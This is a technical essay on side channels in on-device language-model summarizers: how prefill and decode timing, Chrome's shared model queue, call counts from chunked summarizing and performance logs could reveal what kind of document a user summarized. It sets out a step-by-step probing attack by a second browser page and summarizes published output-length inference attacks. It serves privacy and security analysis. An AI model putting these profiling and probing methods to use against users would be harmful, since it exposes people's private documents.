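# Inferring document type from the token timing of on-device summarizers

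## How an on-device summarizer generates text and what an observer can time

An on-device summarizer is a language model that runs on a phone or laptop and shortens a document without sending it to a server. Desktop Chrome has a built-in Summarizer, which Google documents for web developers in *Summarize with built-in AI* (2024), and Android gives app developers a similar feature. Both run Gemini Nano, a small model. Privacy is a large part of the appeal, since a contract or medical report never leaves the device.

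The work still leaves traces, because a processor takes longer over a long document than a short one and draws power while it is busy. A side channel is a way to learn about secret data from by-products like these, without reading the data. The question here is whether the timing of a local summarizer reveals the type of document (contract, medical report, news article, code), as distinct from its wording. The type reveals less than the text itself, but it could still matter to someone who has started summarizing, for example, oncology reports or severance agreements.

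### From document to summary

The software first splits the document into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A tokenizer's vocabulary reflects how often each piece occurred in its training text, so common English words tend to be one token and rare ones several. For the Android summarizer, Google's *GenAI Summarization API* equates 4,000 tokens with about 3,000 words. The count varies with the model. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompt to eight models on a Samsung phone, and the count ranged from 93 to 119 tokens. It varies much more with the language. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) cite earlier findings that English-centred tokenizers can produce up to 13 times as many tokens for a poorly covered language as for English.

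The next phase is prefill, in which the model processes the whole input before it writes anything. It handles all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in a key-value cache, which every later step uses. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as large matrix-by-matrix multiplication, limited by the chip's arithmetic speed. Prefill ends with the first output token, so the delay before that token (the time to first token) mostly measures how long prefill takes.

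In the decode phase, the model writes the summary, normally one token per step. At each step it runs the newest token through the network, reads the cache, picks the next token and appends it. The model does little arithmetic per step but fetches a lot of data, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

A web page that calls Chrome's Summarizer can wait for the finished text (batch mode) or receive it in pieces as the model produces them (streaming). An observer of the output can time both the initial delay and the pace of writing with streaming, but only the total time in batch mode. Generation stops when the model emits a special end token or reaches a length limit.

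### The timing equation

Two phases with two different costs give a simple model:

total time ≈ a × input tokens + b × output tokens

Here a is the time to process one input token and b is the time to write one output token. Each is the inverse of a throughput in tokens per second. Cai and colleagues estimate phone latency with the same sum. *PAGE404* (2026), a study of leakage between programs on a graphics processor (GPU), provides a small direct check. It reports that running time rose linearly with the number of input and output tokens over 20 prompts to Google's Gemma 3 1B model.

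The Android Developers Blog (2025) reports speeds of 510 input tokens and 11 output tokens per second on a Pixel 9 Pro. Generating one output token therefore takes about as long as processing 46 input tokens. The table applies these speeds to invented documents to calculate illustrative times.

| Document | Input tokens | Output tokens | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short email, 150 words | 200 | 30 | 0.4 s | 2.7 s | 3.1 s |
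| Long contract, 9,000 words | 12,000 | 90 | 23.5 s | 8.2 s | 31.7 s |
| Same contract, cut at 4,000 tokens | 4,000 | 90 | 7.8 s | 8.2 s | 16.0 s |

The third row is the realistic one for Android. Google's summarizer accepts fewer than 4,000 tokens, and a developer with a longer text can truncate it, split it or use a cloud service. Truncation gives every document above the limit the same prefill time, so an observer cannot use that time to distinguish a long lease from a thesis.

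Even so, an observer would not need a good clock to tell 3 seconds from 16. But the observer cannot work out from the total alone how much time passed before the first token and how much after it. The short email would also take 16 seconds if its summary ran to 172 tokens. An observer who can see when the first token appears can therefore estimate input length much better than one who sees only the start and the end.

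Faster systems shrink the gap. A later post on the Android Developers Blog (2025) reports that a newer Gemini Nano processes input at 940 tokens per second on the Pixel 10 Pro, which would cut the whole contract's prefill to about 13 seconds. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) lists 8,721 input and 466 output tokens per second for a very small model on an iPad Pro M5. If speeds measured on 512 tokens held for 12,000, the email would take under a tenth of a second and the whole contract about 1.6 seconds.

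Neither a nor b is truly constant, because both prefill and decode take longer per token as the input grows. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) found that prefill on a Galaxy S25's main processor took 8.9 seconds for 2,000 tokens and 63.5 seconds for 8,000, about seven times as long for four times the input. Decode slowed from 33.6 to 19.7 tokens per second, since each step had more cache to read. This does little to hinder an observer, because longer documents still take longer to process and the slower decoding is a second hint of length.

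Studies differ on whether prefill or decoding takes longer. Zhang and colleagues treat prefill as negligible, which is reasonable for short prompts on server hardware. Wang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *lm-Meter*, found the reverse on Pixel phones, where a 1.4-billion-parameter model needed 1.9 seconds per input token and 0.15 seconds per output token. Their software, which was built on a framework called MLC, probably accounts for some of the slow prefill. In Cai and colleagues' tests on a Xiaomi 17, MLC processed 24 input tokens per second, while Qualcomm's own framework, running the same model on the phone's dedicated AI processor (NPU), processed 1,625. A summarizer's input is much longer than its output, so prefill should matter more here than in chat. But to estimate token counts from elapsed time, an observer has to know which model and software are running, and preferably has timed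 them beforehand on the same kind of device.

*Abstracts or full text?* (2026) reports timings for a 0.8-billion-parameter model writing lay summaries, though on a data-centre GPU. The model took 28 minutes 41 seconds to summarize a collection of biomedical abstracts and 1 hour 19 minutes to summarize the full papers. The papers are many times longer than their abstracts but took less than three times as long to summarize, presumably because the model had to write summaries in both runs.

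### Why writing speed alone says little

In plain decoding, a model generates legal prose at the same speed as a news story, because every step loads the full set of model weights from memory and performs the same operations on them, whichever word comes out. Generating "indemnify" takes as long as generating "hello", provided each is one token and the preceding text is equally long.

Measured speeds are correspondingly steady. When Cai and colleagues repeated their runs of one model on the Xiaomi 17, decode speed varied by 0.06% to 4.6%, depending on the framework. They had cooled the phone, switched it to airplane mode and disabled background services, so daily use will be noisier. They also fixed the workload and did not compare genres, so the conclusion that genre makes no difference rests on the mechanism rather than their data.

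Throughput depends mainly on the device and its software. The same model generated about 10 to 56 tokens per second across four phones and several frameworks. An observer can therefore infer a good deal about the device from its speed, and *Living off the Local Model* (2026), a study of attacks that use browser-embedded models, mentions earlier work in which response speed revealed a machine's hardware class. The only clue to the document is that generation slows down with long inputs. Some NPU software removes most of this difference by reserving a large fixed context in advance, often 4,096 tokens, and processing all of it at every step even when the document is short.

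### Where the document does affect the time

The dependence on the document enters elsewhere:

- Input length drives prefill, up to any truncation limit. This is probably the strongest signal for document type, and a crude one, since a long email thread and a short lease may have the same length.
- Summary length drives decode. Developers often restrict it. Chrome's default is a list of at most three bullet points, and its longest setting allows seven, which leaves a dense contract little room to produce a longer summary than a news story.
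- Tokens per word change both counts. Language has the largest documented effect. Drug names, citations and code probably fragment more than plain prose does.
- Speculative decoding, in which the system checks several cheaply guessed tokens at once, lets predictable text come out faster, an effect that *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) classes as a confidentiality leak.
- Diffusion language models, which settle many tokens together over repeated passes, have a similar dependence. On phones, *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* (2026) found noticeably different generation times across four datasets under the same setup.
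- Image tiling matters for scans and photographs, because some models cut a picture into a number of pieces that depends on its dimensions.
- Early stops and refusals produce very short outputs. If a model declines to summarize certain material, a graphic injury report for instance, the brevity itself is informative.

### Who could be timing

The observers who matter are those who can time a summarizer but don't have the document. A news site that passes its own article to Chrome's Summarizer already has the article, and a mail app already has the mail, so neither learns anything from the timing, however precise.

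The most obvious observer is another app on the same phone. Ehsani and colleagues wrote an ordinary Android app that logged battery voltage, current and temperature every 100 milliseconds on an unmodified Galaxy S25 Ultra while a model ran. They built it to measure energy use, and it needed no special privileges. At Pixel 9 Pro speeds a token appears about every 91 milliseconds, so such a log is too coarse to count individual tokens, but it would plausibly show when a 16-second job began and ended. It is unclear whether it could do so during ordinary phone use, because the experimenters suppressed background tasks and let the phone cool for 200 seconds between runs.

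A second web page can observe less. According to Google, only the top-level page and frames from the same site can call the Summarizer by default, and a frame from elsewhere needs explicit permission. A page in another tab does not receive the first page's summary or its timings. It might detect a slowdown in its own work while the model occupies the processor, but this is conjecture in this case.

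Wang and colleagues explain that even the app calling a model gets only a coarse duration for the whole call, which includes overhead from the layers in between. To measure prefill and decode separately, they had to place timers inside the engine that runs the model. If a developer does the same and sends the resulting performance logs to an analytics service, anyone who reads them there can see both times.

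A network observer sees nothing of a purely local run. For texts over the limit, however, software may send the work to a server, which is one of the options Google lists. The long contract is therefore the document most likely to leave the phone. Its traffic will normally be encrypted, but an observer can still see the sizes and timing of the packets.

The last observer is a person within reach of the device. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that recovers output tokens and user prompts from the device's physical emanations, which differ between decode steps because each step performs a computation specific to its token. An attacker who can do that does not need to guess the document type from timing.

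### The missing experiment

*A Survey* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists execution time, power use and memory access patterns as side channels of on-device language models. But as of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that tries to tell contracts from medical reports or news articles by timing a local text summarizer from outside.

Related experiments each address part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues show that the number of output tokens can reveal a class, but their classes were the target language of a translation and the answer to a two-way classification, and their attacker knew the task and the input length. Neither result establishes that summaries of contracts and news differ in length. *Shape and Substance* (2026) has the closest setting, with a local model and an attacker who needs no privileges, but it targets information about images. *A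 Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) recovers output length from another program on the same machine, as a hostile app would want to do, but the machine is a two-socket server with separate GPUs. *Whisper Leak* (2025) infers the topic of a prompt, the secret most like document type, but it relies on encrypted packets, which a local summarizer does not send.

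These results make each step of the attack plausible. Multiplying their success rates would not show how often an attacker could identify a contract on a phone, because each rate applies only to the hardware and document classes tested, and to an attacker who had practised on the same system.

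## What browser summarizers and performance logs expose by design

Without a direct experiment, documentation and source code can still show which timings and counts the software exposes in normal use. Chrome's Summarizer gives detailed information to the page that calls it and possibly a vague hint to other pages. Performance logs can contain exact token counts, which anyone with access to the log can read.

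### Summary types and length caps

The Summarizer API lets a web page use the browser's built-in model. Its draft specification, *Writing Assistance APIs*, comes from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, which is part of W3C, the web's main standards body. The draft is not on W3C's standards track, and it leaves much of the behaviour to browser makers.

A page sets a summarizer's type, format and length when creating it and cannot change them afterwards. It then passes text to the summarizer through either the batch call, `summarize()`, or the streaming call, `summarizeStreaming()`. In the draft, both calls run the same process, but the batch call collects the pieces and releases them together. The batch call therefore hides the pace of generation from the page's own scripts, though the model runs for just as long. The draft also lets the browser decide how large each streamed piece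 is, so the number of pieces does not necessarily match the number of tokens.

Google lists these maximum lengths for Chrome:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 12 words | 17 words | 22 words |
| Key points (the default) | 3 bullets | 5 bullets | 7 bullets |
| Quick overview ("tldr") or teaser | 1 sentence | 3 sentences | 5 sentences |

Caps like these reduce the information that output length can carry. Suppose short headlines run from 8 to 12 words. Their five possible lengths carry at most 2.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 5), while a summary of 50 to 500 tokens has 451 possible lengths and can carry up to 8.8 bits. A headline's length would reveal the full 2.3 bits about document type only if each type produced its own characteristic length, and a model with a 12-word limit will probably write close to 12 words whether the text is a lease or a blood test.

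Bullet and sentence caps are looser because they limit the number of items, not the words in each. Three bullets might take 90 tokens for a contract and 40 for an email. At the Pixel 9 Pro's 11 output tokens per second, that would be a difference of about 4.5 seconds. Whether Gemini Nano writes longer bullets for contracts is an open question. The caps are also only guidance, and the Web Machine Learning Community Group warns that language models may not count words reliably.

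An observer also needs to know which setting a site uses, since a seven-bullet summary of a short email may take longer to generate than a headline for a contract. The setting is normally in the site's JavaScript, which any visitor can read.

### Long documents need more calls

Chrome also limits the input. In an October 2025 reply to Weitgenant's *Questions About Prompt API vs. Summarizer API* (2025), Thomas Steiner of Google gave the limit as 6,000 tokens for the Summarizer and 9,216 for the Prompt API, which lets pages send free-form instructions to the same base model. The Summarizer's earlier limit was 1,024. A January reply to Mummery's *How to get context window size and other parameters* (2026) still showed 9,216 for the Prompt API. The Summarizer's limit may have changed since, and Steiner advised developers never to hard-code it. A page can read the current value from the `inputQuota`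 property.

At four tokens to three words, 6,000 tokens is about 4,500 words, which is enough for most letters and news articles but not for the 9,000-word contract in the earlier timing example.

Google's *Scale client-side summarization in small context windows* (2025) recommends a technique called "summary of summaries" for such documents. The page splits the text into chunks of up to 3,000 characters (about 750 tokens), preferably at paragraph breaks, and summarizes each chunk separately. It then joins the partial summaries and summarizes the result. If the joined text is still too long, the page repeats the procedure on the summaries. Google used this technique to reduce the technical standard for Internet Relay Chat from 110,030 characters to a 309-character summary.

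The table estimates how many calls this takes, assuming partial summaries of 400 characters (100 tokens) each and no overlap between chunks. The article and the contract are invented examples. The times are based on Pixel 9 Pro speeds to give a sense of scale, although Chrome's Summarizer runs on desktops and Chromebooks.

| Text | Characters | Calls on the text | Calls on summaries | Total calls | Estimated time |
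|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article, 1,500 words | 8,000 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 min |
| Contract, 9,000 words | 48,000 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 3.5 min |
| Chat standard, 17,560 words | 110,030 | 37 | 7 | 44 | 7.7 min |

When a summarizer splits a document, the number of calls grows almost in proportion to the document's length, which distinguishes a long lease from a thesis even though the two look alike when truncated. Splitting also weakens the length caps, because a cap applies to each call and not to the whole document. The model writes about 2,000 tokens while summarizing the contract, though the user sees only the last 100.

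However, the developer chooses the chunk size. A site that filled the whole 6,000-token limit would need about three calls for the contract instead of 20. An observer would have to know how the site splits text to estimate a document's length from the number of calls, but this is usually visible in the site's code.

### Could a second page detect a busy model?

Only the calling page receives the summary and its timings. But a language model takes up a lot of memory, and the Web Machine Learning Community Group describes a common arrangement in which the browser loads the model once and shares it between pages. One page's use of the model might then delay another's.

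The draft treats this as a matter of fairness and says browsers should keep one page from interfering too much with another, for example when a background tab calls the model in a tight loop. The group suggests queuing, rate limiting, abuse detection and different treatment for background pages, but does not mandate any particular strategy. The draft's privacy and security sections do not discuss whether the delay itself could reveal one page's activity to another.

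Chrome's source code suggests that requests sometimes wait. In a file from Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, the object for a loaded model has a list of pending tasks and a single flag for whether a task is running. Another Chromium (2025) file queues requests within a session because the software cannot currently run several at once. Neither file shows how Chrome schedules requests from two different pages, but a shared queue is a reasonable guess.

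If such a queue exists, an attack could work as follows. No one appears to have measured it, so this is analysis, not an experimental result.

1. The user opens a malicious page and clicks somewhere on it, and the page creates a summarizer.
2. The page requests a headline for a single sentence, over and over, and records how long each request takes. At Pixel speeds an idle model would answer in about 1.5 seconds.
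3. In another tab, the user summarizes a document. The next probe has to wait for that job to finish, so it takes much longer than 1.5 seconds.
4. The extra delay gives the attacker a rough estimate of how long the user's job took.

This would be precise enough to separate an email that takes 3 seconds to summarize from a contract that takes 32. It might work even better on a document that the user's page splits into chunks. The page normally waits for each summary before sending the next chunk, so a probe could run between two chunks. The attacker would then see roughly one delayed probe per chunk and could count them.

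The attacker could also calibrate the measurement on the victim's machine by timing texts of known length through the same API. Most other observers would have to find out the device and model first. Calibration has become more useful because Chrome's summarizer may now run on different models. According to the minutes of W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the group agreed in April to let developers request speed or capability, or leave the choice to the browser. Jaewon Lee of Google explained that Chrome would have two models and does not tell the page which one it selected. The following month, Google (2026) announced that Gemma 197M, a very small model, could power the summarizer. If the attacker's page and the user's page get different models, the calibration will be wrong, and the two pages may not share a queue.

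Even with a successful probe, the attacker would learn only that something kept the model busy for about 30 seconds, not which site was responsible or whether the job was a summary. A chatbot that uses the Prompt API could keep the same base model busy for just as long. The delay would also include both prefill and decode, and the attacker could not separate them from the total alone.

Several practical obstacles stand in the way:

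- The malicious page has to be open in the same browser while the user is summarizing.
- MDN's *Summarizer API*, part of a widely used reference for web developers, notes that the specification requires recent user interaction before a page can create a summarizer. This is a weak barrier, since the draft does not ask for a new click with each later request. For the Prompt API, *Living off the Local Model* reports that a page needs a user gesture to start the model download but not to use the model afterwards.
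- Constant probing would slow down the user's own summary and keep the processor busy, which the user might notice.
- Employers can switch the feature off. Bogadi (2026), in *Intent to Ship*, describes an enterprise policy that blocks Chrome's built-in AI functions.

The fairness measures in the draft would not necessarily help, because queuing produces the delay that the attacker measures. Chromium code for these objects shows that Chrome can also set the priority of a page's session, but giving the active tab priority over a background tab would only lengthen the wait that a background probe measures. Rate limiting would help more, because an attacker restricted to one request a minute could easily miss a 30-second job and could not count chunks.

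Model loading time may provide a second, coarser signal. The same Chromium file sets a default timeout of five minutes, after which an idle model is released. If reloading takes noticeably longer than using a model already in memory, the delay on a page's first request could show whether anything had used the model in the last few minutes. The attacker would get one reading at a time, because the request loads the model and restarts the timer.

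Research on other shared browser resources makes such signals plausible. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, cites work that found timing channels, caused by shared resource pools, between separate browsing contexts in all major browsers. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *What Browsers Do in the Shaders*, tested whether a web page could detect when another program was using the graphics processor. On an Apple M1 machine, the test page distinguished active from idle with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect, using only coarse timing. The other program was a synthetic workload outside the browser, so the result supports detecting activity but not inferring document length from it.

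W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, raised security concerns about the Prompt API in August 2025 and said they applied equally to the Writing Assistance APIs (Cáceres, 2025). One concern was that the proposal did not clearly address leaks of history or contamination between sites. Domenic Denicola, a former editor of the draft, replied that the reviewers had not read the specification carefully, and pointed to the text of the Writing Assistance APIs. That text addresses several leaks between sites. For instance, it forbids browsers to train models on user input, which could otherwise resurface on another site, but it has no equivalent rule for delays.

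### Identifying the device is a different leak

Much of the published privacy work on browser models concerns fingerprinting, in which a site recognizes a device or browser by its characteristics. The speed of a model can help with this. But a fingerprint should stay the same whether the user summarizes a contract or a recipe, so it can't be used to infer the type of document.

Santos-Grueiro's study includes both kinds of measurement and keeps them separate. In the fingerprinting part, volunteers ran graphics tests in their browsers. All 1,095 completed records had distinct signatures, so the devices in the sample were easy to tell apart, though the exact signatures were less stable on repeat visits. These fingerprinting results don't show whether a page could identify what another page was doing.

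The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft discusses how a model's download status could be used for fingerprinting. If one model serves all the writing functions, the status has four possible values and gives a site two bits of information. The draft lets browsers hide this status until a page has taken the more demanding step of creating a summarizer. *EvoCache* (2026) examines a similar leak, in which a malicious site requests a model and times the installation. A fast installation suggests that the user already has the model from another site.

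Download status can occasionally reveal something about content. The group gives the example of a translator between English and a minority language, whose presence on a device may itself be sensitive. A summarizer with separate downloads for each language could have the same problem, though it would expose the language of past documents, not their type. The group suggests that browsers could fake a download to give users some deniability.

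### Performance logs record the counts directly

Many runtimes routinely report token counts, so a log reader may not need to infer them from timing. Ollama, a popular program for running models on a laptop, returns the number of input and output tokens with each response, along with the time spent on each phase, the loading time and the total time. llama.cpp, an engine used in many local AI programs, reports similar figures. Developers use these figures to find out why a response was slow.

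These programs return the figures alongside the text, and a careful developer might log the figures and discard the text. The generative AI conventions in OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for collecting performance data, encourage this by defining fields for input tokens, output tokens and duration while making it optional to record prompts and responses. The resulting log contains none of the text but still shows the size of every document.

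A website can build much the same record from Chrome's Summarizer. The API's `measureInputUsage()` function returns the size of a text before the page summarizes it, and MDN's *Summarizer* shows how to compare that size with the limit. The Web Machine Learning Community Group allows browsers to report the size in tokens or in another measure roughly proportional to length. The page can time the call with its own clock, measure the length of the summary, and send these numbers to an outside analytics company without the document.

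Google's diagnostics for Chrome are less revealing to outsiders. For the Prompt API, Bogadi lists detailed performance traces, an internal page with the model's status, and counters for each function. The counters record that sites use a function but not the length of their texts. The traces, which are meant for debugging, may contain more, but an observer would need access to the machine or to a shared trace. Apple similarly lets developers profile the latency of its on-device model in Instruments, its performance analysis tool.

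### What one log line narrows down

Consider an invented entry from a summarizer on a laptop:

`2026-11-12 22:41 task=summarize input_tokens=11840 output_tokens=212 prefill_ms=29600 decode_ms=10600`

The input count includes the app's fixed instructions to the model. Anyone with the same app can measure these by summarizing a very short text. If the instructions take up 140 tokens, the document accounts for the other 11,700, or about 8,800 words of English. That is too long for a typical email, news article or single test result. It could be a long contract, a research paper, a meeting transcript or a bundle of medical records. It could also be a shorter document in a language that the tokenizer breaks into more pieces.

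How much this helps depends on what the user normally summarizes. Suppose that 12 of the user's last 200 documents were contracts, so a guess of "contract" would be right 6% of the time. Suppose also that ten of the 200 were roughly this length: five research papers, three contracts and two transcripts. The log entry then raises the probability of a contract from 6% to 30%, so a guess of "contract" would still be wrong 70% of the time.

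The output count adds little if the app caps its summaries, but other fields may add a lot. A task name such as `summarize_lease` would identify the document type without any timing data, and a series of long documents summarized late at night in the week before a court date might suggest legal documents.

When the token counts are known, the two durations mostly reveal the laptop's speed. Dividing them by the counts gives 2.5 milliseconds per input token and 50 per output token, and these rates would be similar for other documents of this length. Removing the counts but leaving the durations is risky, because someone who knew the laptop's speed from an older entry could divide 29,600 milliseconds by 2.5 and recover the 11,840 input tokens. On a real device the result would be approximate, but still enough to distinguish a contract from an email.

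An exact token count can also confirm a guess about a specific document, which a rough duration cannot. An employer who suspects that a worker has been summarizing the company's severance agreement could run the agreement through the same tokenizer and check whether the counts match. If 1,000 other documents were spread evenly between 5,000 and 15,000 tokens, an average of only 0.1 of them would share any particular count. A match would therefore be strong evidence, provided the app and the employer extracted the text in the same way. An extra page header or a different employee's name could shift the count by a few tokens, so the employer might have to accept near matches, which would increase the number of false matches.

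## Inferring a class from the number of output tokens

A log entry or a timer may reveal how many tokens a model wrote, but the number helps identify a document's type only if some types lead to longer outputs than others. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published the closest test of this idea. They tested whether the length of a reply reveals which of two labels a model has given a text or the language of a translation, but they did not study summaries.

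Their attacker is on the network between a user and a server. Encryption hides the text, so the attacker sees only the size of the request, the size of the reply and the time between them. The attacker also knows what the application does and can use it like any other customer.

### Profiling, attack and the threshold rule

In the classification tests, an application gives a text one of two labels and then explains its choice. In one task, the model reads two arguments about the death penalty and decides whether they make the same point. Google's Gemma 2 9B tended to write longer explanations for "not similar" than for "similar", so the length of the explanation is a clue to the label.

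The attack has a profiling phase (steps 1 and 2) and an attack phase (step 3):

1. The attacker submits 200 texts, 100 for each label, and records the length of each text, the label and the number of output tokens.
2. From these records, the attacker works out the threshold that best separates the two labels.
3. When someone else sends a request, the attacker checks whether the output count is above or below the threshold and guesses the label accordingly.

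A fixed threshold would work badly, because the length of the input also affects the length of the explanation. The rule corrects for this:

threshold = α × input length in bytes + β

Suppose profiling gives α = 0.05 and β = 40 (invented values). The threshold is then 60 tokens for a 400-byte text and 90 tokens for a 1,000-byte text. An explanation of 75 tokens would suggest the wordier label for the first text and the terser label for the second.

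The attacker also wants a threshold that works about equally well for both labels. Precision is the share of guesses of a given label that turn out to be right. Zhang and colleagues chose α and β to maximize this score:

(precision 1 + precision 2) / 2 − 0.5 × |precision 1 − precision 2|

Precisions of 72% and 68% score 68, while precisions of 90% and 50% score 50, although both pairs average 70%. The reported success rates are plain averages, without the penalty.

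### Results on 12 classification tasks

Zhang and colleagues used all 12 two-label tasks in Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks. The tasks included deciding whether a social media post is intentionally offensive, whether a summary matches a product review, and whether a sentence is a question.

Each prompt contained a few worked examples, each with a label and an explanation. Models tend to imitate such examples, so the experimenters varied their length. When the examples for both labels were equally long, the attack on Gemma 2 9B succeeded 63.1% of the time with one-sentence explanations and 66.7% with three-sentence ones. Random guessing would give 50%.

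Average success rose by about 15 points when the examples exaggerated the model's own tendency by giving long explanations for the label that the model already explained at greater length. Reversing this pattern in the examples lowered average success to 55%.

For a summarizer, the 63% to 67% range is the more relevant result, because a developer has little reason to write a prompt whose examples pair contracts with long summaries and news with short ones. This range is an average over tasks that differed considerably. With 200 test inputs per task, the margin of error for each is roughly 7 points, so a task at 55% might not leak anything.

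One task asked whether a comment was "hope speech", meaning encouraging or supportive content. The attack succeeded about 50% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, whatever the examples, but about 82% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An attacker therefore has to profile the victim's model, because a label that makes one model wordy may have no effect on another.

The experimenters compared seven models on five of the tasks, using the exaggerated examples. Average success ranged from 72.3% for Llama 3.2 3B to 93.1% for GPT-4o mini, with no consistent relationship to model size. Randomness in a model's word choices, which the temperature setting controls, gave little protection. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 lowered success from 82.9% to 80.8% on Gemma 2 9B and raised it slightly on GPT-4o.

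These models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times. No one appears to have published a rerun of the classification test on models from 2025 or 2026. Later work has mostly taken other approaches. *Whisper Leak*, for example, uses the sequence of packet sizes and timings during a reply instead of the total token count. The 2024 results show the effect in three model families, but its size in a current phone model is unknown.

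### Recovering the language of a translation

The translation attack uses two features that depend less on how much text the user sends:

- token density = output bytes / output tokens
- length ratio = output bytes / input bytes

Density differs between languages because a tokenizer splits text in some languages into smaller pieces. The length ratio differs partly because some scripts take more bytes per letter. A Cyrillic letter normally takes two bytes and an unaccented Latin letter one, so a Russian translation has far more bytes than its English original.

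For each language, Zhang and colleagues recorded the distribution of the two features across 1,000 translated sentences. They then picked the language whose distribution was closest to that of a user's translations.

With a translation model called Tower and nine possible target languages, the attack identified the language 48.0% of the time from a single request, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 66.3% with 10 requests, 76.5% with 30 and 82.5% with 50. Either feature alone gave about 70% with 50 requests, so each adds information that the other lacks.

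Accuracy varied widely by language. The attack identified Chinese, Russian and Korean with 100% accuracy, but Spanish only a little over half the time, because it confused Spanish with related languages such as Portuguese and Italian. The same might be true of document types, since a lease and an employment contract would probably be harder to tell apart than a lease and a text message.

The success rate fell only to 79.1% when the experimenters tested the profiles on European Parliament proceedings instead of sentences from the original collection.

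The gain from repeated requests depends on the user translating into the same language every time, which is realistic for someone who translates foreign texts into their own language. But a person who summarizes 50 documents will probably have a mixture of types, and averaging over them would blur the differences, so the single-request result is the fairer comparison for one summary.

Language inference could carry over to a summarizer if the observer has a performance log that records both characters and tokens. Someone who only times the model does not know how many bytes it wrote, so they can't calculate density. If one summary has 900 characters and 200 tokens, and another from the same model has 900 characters and 450 tokens, the two are probably in different languages. This might reveal that the user reads documents in Korean, but it would not identify a medical report.

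### Replacing the token count with a timer

So far the attacker has known the exact number of output tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees only when the request was sent and when the complete reply arrived.

They first measured the correlation between time and the number of output tokens, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It was at least 0.987 for all four models on a local workstation with a professional graphics card, and 0.370 for GPT-4o over the internet. Squaring these correlations shows that the token count accounts for at least 97% of the variation in time on the local machine and about 14% for GPT-4o.

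Timing is noisier on a server because it handles other customers' requests at the same time, its load changes during the day, and the network adds delay. GPT-4o's time per token varied more than twofold, while network delay varied by about 30%, so the server was the main source of noise. The experimenters suspected that speed-ups such as speculative decoding also contributed.

Network delays and other customers' requests don't affect the timing of an on-device summarizer. It normally processes one request at a time, as Zhang and colleagues also assumed, and the hardware stays the same from one document to the next. An attacker can therefore calibrate once and reuse the result, as long as the phone does not slow down from heat or heavy use by other apps. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, the attacker calibrates on one run of a program,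 learning to convert duration into output length, and applies the conversion to a new run.

Timing worked nearly as well as counting tokens for most classification tasks. With three exaggerated examples per label, average success on the local Gemma 2 9B was 75.8%, 3.5 points lower than with exact counts. More than half of that loss came from the task about offensive posts, where success fell by 21.7 points. The experimenters blamed an imbalance between the two labels, which led the scoring rule to choose a poor threshold. Without this task, the average loss would be 1.8 points.

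The attack also worked over the noisy connection to GPT-4o, with an average success rate of 74.7%. The attacker sent a test request every minute and used the median of five recent measurements to correct for the server's current speed. A weak overall correlation therefore offers little protection if an attacker can track the noise.

However, the near-perfect local correlation depends on short inputs, and the inputs in these tests were mostly a sentence or two long. With a long document, prefill takes up much of the total time, so an observer also needs to see when the first token appears or know the document's length to infer the output count.

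### Why a summary is a harder case than an explanation

In the classification tests, the model writes a label and then justifies it. Some labels take more justification than others, so the label can directly affect the length of the output. A summarizer does not normally state or justify a document's type, so the type can affect the summary's length only indirectly, for example because a contract has more points to cover than an email.

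The results would carry over better to an assistant that labels documents, such as a mail app that marks a message as urgent and gives a reason, or a tool that sorts files into "medical" and "other" with a short explanation. In both cases the observer would be trying to recover a label that the model has written.

The attacker in these tests also knows the task and that there are only two possible answers, whereas an attacker using another app on a phone may not even know that the model was writing a summary.

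The tests also did not impose a firm length limit, so the explanations could vary in length. Caps like Chrome's reduce the variation but do not always remove it. Asking for explanations of a fixed length weakened the attack on GPT-4o but not on Gemma 2. *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short scientific summaries, found that every model tested except Gemma 3 substantially overshot the intended length.

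### Does summary length vary with genre?

The attack could work on summaries only if their length depends on the type of document. *UniSumEval* (2024), a benchmark for judging summaries, provides the most useful figures because it used the same prompt for nine genres. Nine models summarized 25 texts from each genre. The last column of the table gives the estimated time to write each average summary at the Pixel 9 Pro's 11 tokens per second, assuming four tokens for every three words.

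| Genre | Average document, words | Average summary, words | Range of summaries, words | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle guide | 66 | 44 | 5–152 | 5.3 s |
| Everyday dialogue | 154 | 43 | 7–128 | 5.3 s |
| Booking dialogue | 252 | 64 | 10–125 | 7.8 s |
| News | 674 | 106 | 19–420 | 12.8 s |
| Meeting | 978 | 89 | 7–713 | 10.8 s |
| Interview | 1,635 | 113 | 17–572 | 13.7 s |
| Medical paper | 3,220 | 165 | 4–2,349 | 20.0 s |
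| Science fiction | 6,085 | 110 | 2–312 | 13.3 s |
| Government report | 6,264 | 156 | 4–764 | 18.9 s |

On average, a summary of a medical paper would take about 7 seconds longer to write than a summary of a news article, which even a crude timer could detect. But the ranges overlap so much that a 100-word summary could have come from any of the nine genres. Some of this overlap arises because the table combines nine models. An observer who knew which model was running would see less overlap, though the published figures do not show how much less.

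Summary length also adds little information beyond document length. Across the nine genres, the rank correlation between average document length and average summary length is 0.88. Document length varies by a factor of 95 between the shortest and longest genres, while summary length varies by a factor of less than 4. *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar contrast in its multilingual data, where source documents typically average thousands of tokens and reference summaries average no more than 200. An observer who can measure both lengths should therefore expect document length to be the better clue, unless the software truncates the document.

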